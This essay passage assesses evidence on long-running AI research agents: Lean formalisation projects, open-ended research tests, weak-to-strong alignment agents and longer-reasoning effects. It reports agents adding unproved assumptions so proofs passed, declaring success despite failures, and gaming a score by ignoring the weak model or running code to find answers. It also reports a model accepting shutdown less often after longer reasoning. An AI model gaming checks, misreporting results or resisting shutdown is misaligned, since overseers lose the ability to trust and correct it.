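AI agents also have less experience of long tasks than an emulation would. Shen and colleagues note that training models on long runs is expensive, and developers have had few long tests to practise on. An adult has decades of practice at keeping a job and returning to a plan after an interruption, though no person has practised pursuing one project for 200 years. Some of the collapses in the first Vending-Bench probably came from inexperience that an emulation wouldn't share. The steadiness of the newest models fits this explanation,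 though better general ability could also account for it.

A language model's work can deteriorate over a long run, even though the model doesn't get tired in any biological sense. Engineers who removed tiredness from an emulation therefore might not get a mind that could work indefinitely. People, too, look to their past behaviour when deciding what to do next, and may carry on with a plan partly because they have already defended it. A fast researcher who reread fifty years of notes in favour of one theory might keep supporting it partly to stay consistent with those notes.

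Finally, these agents received their goals in a few sentences of instructions. Such goals are more like a project brief, which people do forget and reinterpret, than like a person's concern for other people, which isn't an instruction that someone could leave out of a summary. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether a fast researcher would keep working on the assigned problem than about whether the researcher would stay kind.

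They also cover short periods compared with those in the upload proposal. The trading runs lasted around 100,000 tokens, which a person could say aloud in a working day. Even the text from a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 would take less than a year to say aloud.

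## AI agents that do research for days

An agent can keep the same goal for a simulated year and still pursue it badly, as the vending businesses showed. A fast researcher needs research judgment as well as a stable goal. Language-model agents now do research for days at a time, and how well they do it seems to depend largely on whether a computer can check the work.

### Proofs a computer can check

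Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. Translating an existing proof into Lean, which mathematicians call formalising it, is slow because the translation must include even the steps a human reader would take for granted.

In August 2026, dozens of agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995.

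People made few decisions during the run. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no mathematics except a one-line statement of the theorem. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which part to finish first. The agents split the proof into almost 30,000 smaller theorems, decided which to attempt next and checked each other's statements.

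But the agents had a published proof to follow, and people had to intervene to keep the project from failing. Anthropic reports that in early attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had helped design, which maps all the statements and what each depends on.

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it can't determine which route to try or when to give up on one. Anthropic's timeline of the run includes some good decisions of this kind. On day 3, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's plan. The second agent agreed and dropped the plan, but noted that the statement it had been trying to prove might still be true. On day 11, an agent approved a false statement because it had reasoned about a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found the error before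 any agent had tried to write a proof. Claude chose most of the excerpts in the timeline, so they may show the agents at their best.

The agents were worse at predicting how long their work would take. On the morning of day 5, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, and they finished it that evening. Another step, which they expected to take weeks, took two hours and 16 minutes. They may have learned these estimates from people, for whom weeks would be reasonable. An emulation should be less prone to this error, since a month's work would still take it a subjective month.

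Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and with no researcher steering them. The agents had a shared database instead of Prove2Me, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). They finished in 28.7 hours, but they had a head start because they received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first run.

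This was about nine times faster than the first run, but it is weak evidence about speed alone, because the model, the number of agents and the starting material had all changed. The team produced about two billion tokens, which would take one person almost 20 years to say aloud, but each agent's share would take only a week. The team therefore resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence more than one mind living through decades.

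### Where people still had to step in

The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are structures that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it, in roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to formalise it in 24 days.

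| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| What people supplied at the start | The theorem | 60 statements and 47 proved results | A plan with 108 milestones |
| What people did during the run | Set occasional priorities | Nothing, apart from automatic reminders | Directed the agents and reorganised the work |

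Axiom's staff were much more involved than Peng had been. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. The agents claimed tasks, searched for earlier results and wrote the proofs, while human mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles.

Two of those obstacles were failures of judgment. Early on, agents often made a task easier by adding an unproved assumption. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming its piers are strong enough. Lean accepts such a proof because the reasoning is valid. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines of code that relied on these assumptions.

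On 13 October, the agents wrote proofs all day but completed only one of the project's tasks. The remaining problems were so complicated that the agents couldn't tell which of their results brought them closer to the goal. The staff split the problems into smaller pieces and made the agents explain how the pieces would fit together.

The agents also found a gap in an argument published in 1986. Axiom consulted two experts, and one expert's work from 1976 suggested a way around the gap. The agents then devised and proved a new theorem that completed this approach. Afterwards, Axiom's mathematicians noticed a shorter way around the gap that didn't need the new theorem.

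Long runs seem less dangerous when formalising proofs than when running a business. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a system from Tsinghua University that formalised four major theorems about groups. Its longest run lasted 9.17 days, and it had to condense its context hundreds of times. A bad summary could waste the system's time, but it couldn't make the proof checker, Lean, accept a false proof. The system also recorded failed routes to avoid repeating them, and passed doubtful cases to people.

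### What a checker does for a fast researcher

Automatic checking matters a lot at high speed. Suppose one in 100 of a researcher's proposed solutions is right, and the researcher tries them one after another until one seems to work. If a computer can reject every wrong solution, a researcher who thinks ten times faster finds the right one ten times sooner.

Without such a check, the researcher has to judge each solution. Suppose they accept 90 per cent of right solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. The probability that a solution they accept is right is then

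0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%

On average, the researcher accepts a solution after 17 attempts, and that solution is wrong 85 per cent of the time. A faster researcher would reach that point sooner but would still be right only 15 per cent of the time, which is roughly what the hundred-years objection predicts. If better judgment led the researcher to accept only one in every 1,000 wrong solutions, 90 per cent of accepted solutions would be right.

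A second reviewer who was equally fallible but made independent mistakes would raise the original 15 per cent to 77 per cent. A copy of the researcher would probably help much less, because it would have the same blind spots.

### Research without a checker

Open-ended research includes choosing a problem and judging whether an idea is good, and no program can check those decisions. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts in natural language processing rate research ideas without knowing who wrote them. The experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers.

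In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea assigned to them at random. Other experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, which eliminated the model's lead. A fast team that couldn't wait for experiments would have to judge ideas by the first set of scores alone.

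Agents also don't always report that an approach has failed. In January 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra described four attempts to have agents take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper, three of which failed. When a method proved hard to implement, the agents tended to switch to something simpler and more familiar, and they sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. This is a small sample, but the agents in the Fermat run, which had Lean to reject bad proofs and other agents to check their plans, behaved very differently.

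Newer models still have the problem. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected papers that leading agents produced in a test of open-ended AI research.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, also added tasks that require judgment to its tests. It published the results in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

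Uploaded alignment researchers would have to do both kinds of work, designing tests for AI systems and judging conceptual arguments.

### Agents doing alignment research

Some alignment research does come with a score. In April 2026, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues at Anthropic set nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on one such problem, which is how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. It stands in for the problem people would face in supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the gap between the two models that a training method closed:

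share closed = (result − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60, the best possible score is 80, and a method reaches 75, the method has closed 75 per cent of the gap between 60 and 80.

Two human researchers spent seven days adapting existing methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. After five more days, the agents had closed 97 per cent. The result is impressive even though the comparison favors the agents, who worked a combined 800 hours, about seven times the total for two people working eight hours a day for a week.

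The agents' best method carried over only partly to other work. It closed 94 per cent of the gap on new mathematics problems and 47 per cent on coding problems. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, it made no statistically significant difference.

Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Another ran code to find out which answers were correct. The researchers caught these tricks and excluded them. As with the unproved assumptions in Axiom's project, people had to notice that the agents had passed the check without achieving its purpose.

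A fast emulation might be less inclined to cheat, because it would presumably care about the purpose of the research. But it would have the same reason to prefer problems with a score, since those are where its speed produces visible progress.

### Giving the same model more time

The more informative tests keep the model the same and vary only how long it works. Comparing an agent from 2024 with one from 2026 doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the newer model is smarter as well as faster.

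RE-Bench, which METR published in late 2024, compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program run faster. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Both sides could count the best of several attempts.

| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
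| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high |

PaperBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, shows a similar pattern over a longer period. The task is to reproduce the results of a published machine-learning paper from scratch. The company's o1 model was ahead at first, but people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning overtook it after about a day. On three papers, the best human attempts earned 41.4 per cent of the marks after 48 hours, and o1 earned 26.6 per cent.

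These models are now old, and their scores no longer show what agents can do. In METR's original measurements, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, which would make it grow 64-fold in two years. Agents therefore presumably get much further now before they stop making progress, but Axiom's agents still reached that point on 13 October.

The human results are encouraging for emulations, because people did better work when they had more time, and an emulation would start with the same habits. But the people could also run experiments during those 48 hours, which a researcher at k = 1,000 mostly couldn't, so the human scores reflect more feedback as well as more thought.

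### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Reasoning for longer can even make the same model less accurate. Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks that show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant information about probabilities, and has to say how many fruits it has. The more the Claude models reasoned, the more the irrelevant details distracted them. OpenAI's models were less distracted, but sometimes mistook an easy question for a famous puzzle it resembled.

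In another task, which is closer to research, the models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. They relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor, when they reasoned little, but with more reasoning they gave more weight to plausible but weaker predictors, such as sleep and stress. Showing the models a few real examples largely corrected this.

That result is worrying for a mind whose experiments seem to take decades. Without new data, a researcher with a good first guess might reason their way to a more elaborate and less accurate theory. A few results from the outside world might be enough to prevent this.

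When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 per cent. The questions only asked for an opinion, so the fall doesn't show that the model would resist being turned off. But this is one of the few cases in which more thinking time alone, with the same weights, changed a model's answers about values.

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where longer reasoning hurts, so their results don't show how often it does. Longer reasoning usually helps with mathematics and programming.

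In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked whether a model's mistakes are consistent. They gave models the same questions many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have a mean squared error of 16, but averaging many answers from the second model gives about 10, while averaging answers from the first still gives 14.

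Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence". Incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question, its answers became much less consistent. But giving the model a larger reasoning budget made its answers slightly more consistent.

As with the chess players, long thinking is probably more a sign of trouble than a cause of it. A speed-up is more like a larger budget, so the second result is the better guide to its effects. That result is mildly reassuring.

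If variance causes most of a researcher's mistakes, an operator could start several copies from the same saved state and compare their conclusions. This works for answering a question, but less well for a long project in which each decision changes what comes next. It also doesn't correct bias, which is another limit on what more thinking can fix.

The newest models are still inconsistent, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on groups of four similar questions that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but scored only 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and similar questions.

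Given several tries, those five models could find a correct answer in every group of questions, so most of their remaining mistakes were lapses. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, but Gema and colleagues found a bigger problem, which was that extra reasoning could make results worse. GPT-6 Astra also did better with more reasoning in the games that paused while it thought. Longer reasoning seems to help current models on most tasks, though the exam didn't repeat the tasks that older models had struggled with.

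### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on work that a computer can check and how well it does on open-ended work. The usual explanation is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, which is easy when a program can check them but much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with a new research direction.

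The rejected papers and the useless evaluations show a gap. They are weaker evidence that it is growing, because showing growth would require measuring open-ended work at least twice. A verdict of "useful" or "not useful" can also hide progress. If models' evaluations had improved from terrible to nearly good enough, METR's staff would still have rejected all of them.

Recent discoveries are the strongest evidence against the view. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and the work produced new mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. A computer can check a finished proof, but it can't identify in advance which ideas will lead to one. Anyone who finds a long proof has to choose between unfinished approaches and abandon most of them, so these results required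 a good deal of research judgment.

However, the agents didn't have to discover that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, since mathematicians had known that for more than 160 years. They could also test partial results as they worked. Anthropic notes that Claude seems to use unfinished Lean proofs to check its own hypotheses. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, only what formalisation can now do.

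Evidence from AI companies is harder to dismiss, because improving an AI system involves many decisions that no program can check. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But people there still choose many of the projects, and agents could produce a gain of that size by writing code and running experiments faster.

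Judgment seems to improve most where agents can quickly find out that they are wrong. That would explain why they can abandon a bad route in a proof but declare success when an experiment has failed. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, which should show whether agents are improving at open-ended research more slowly or not at all.
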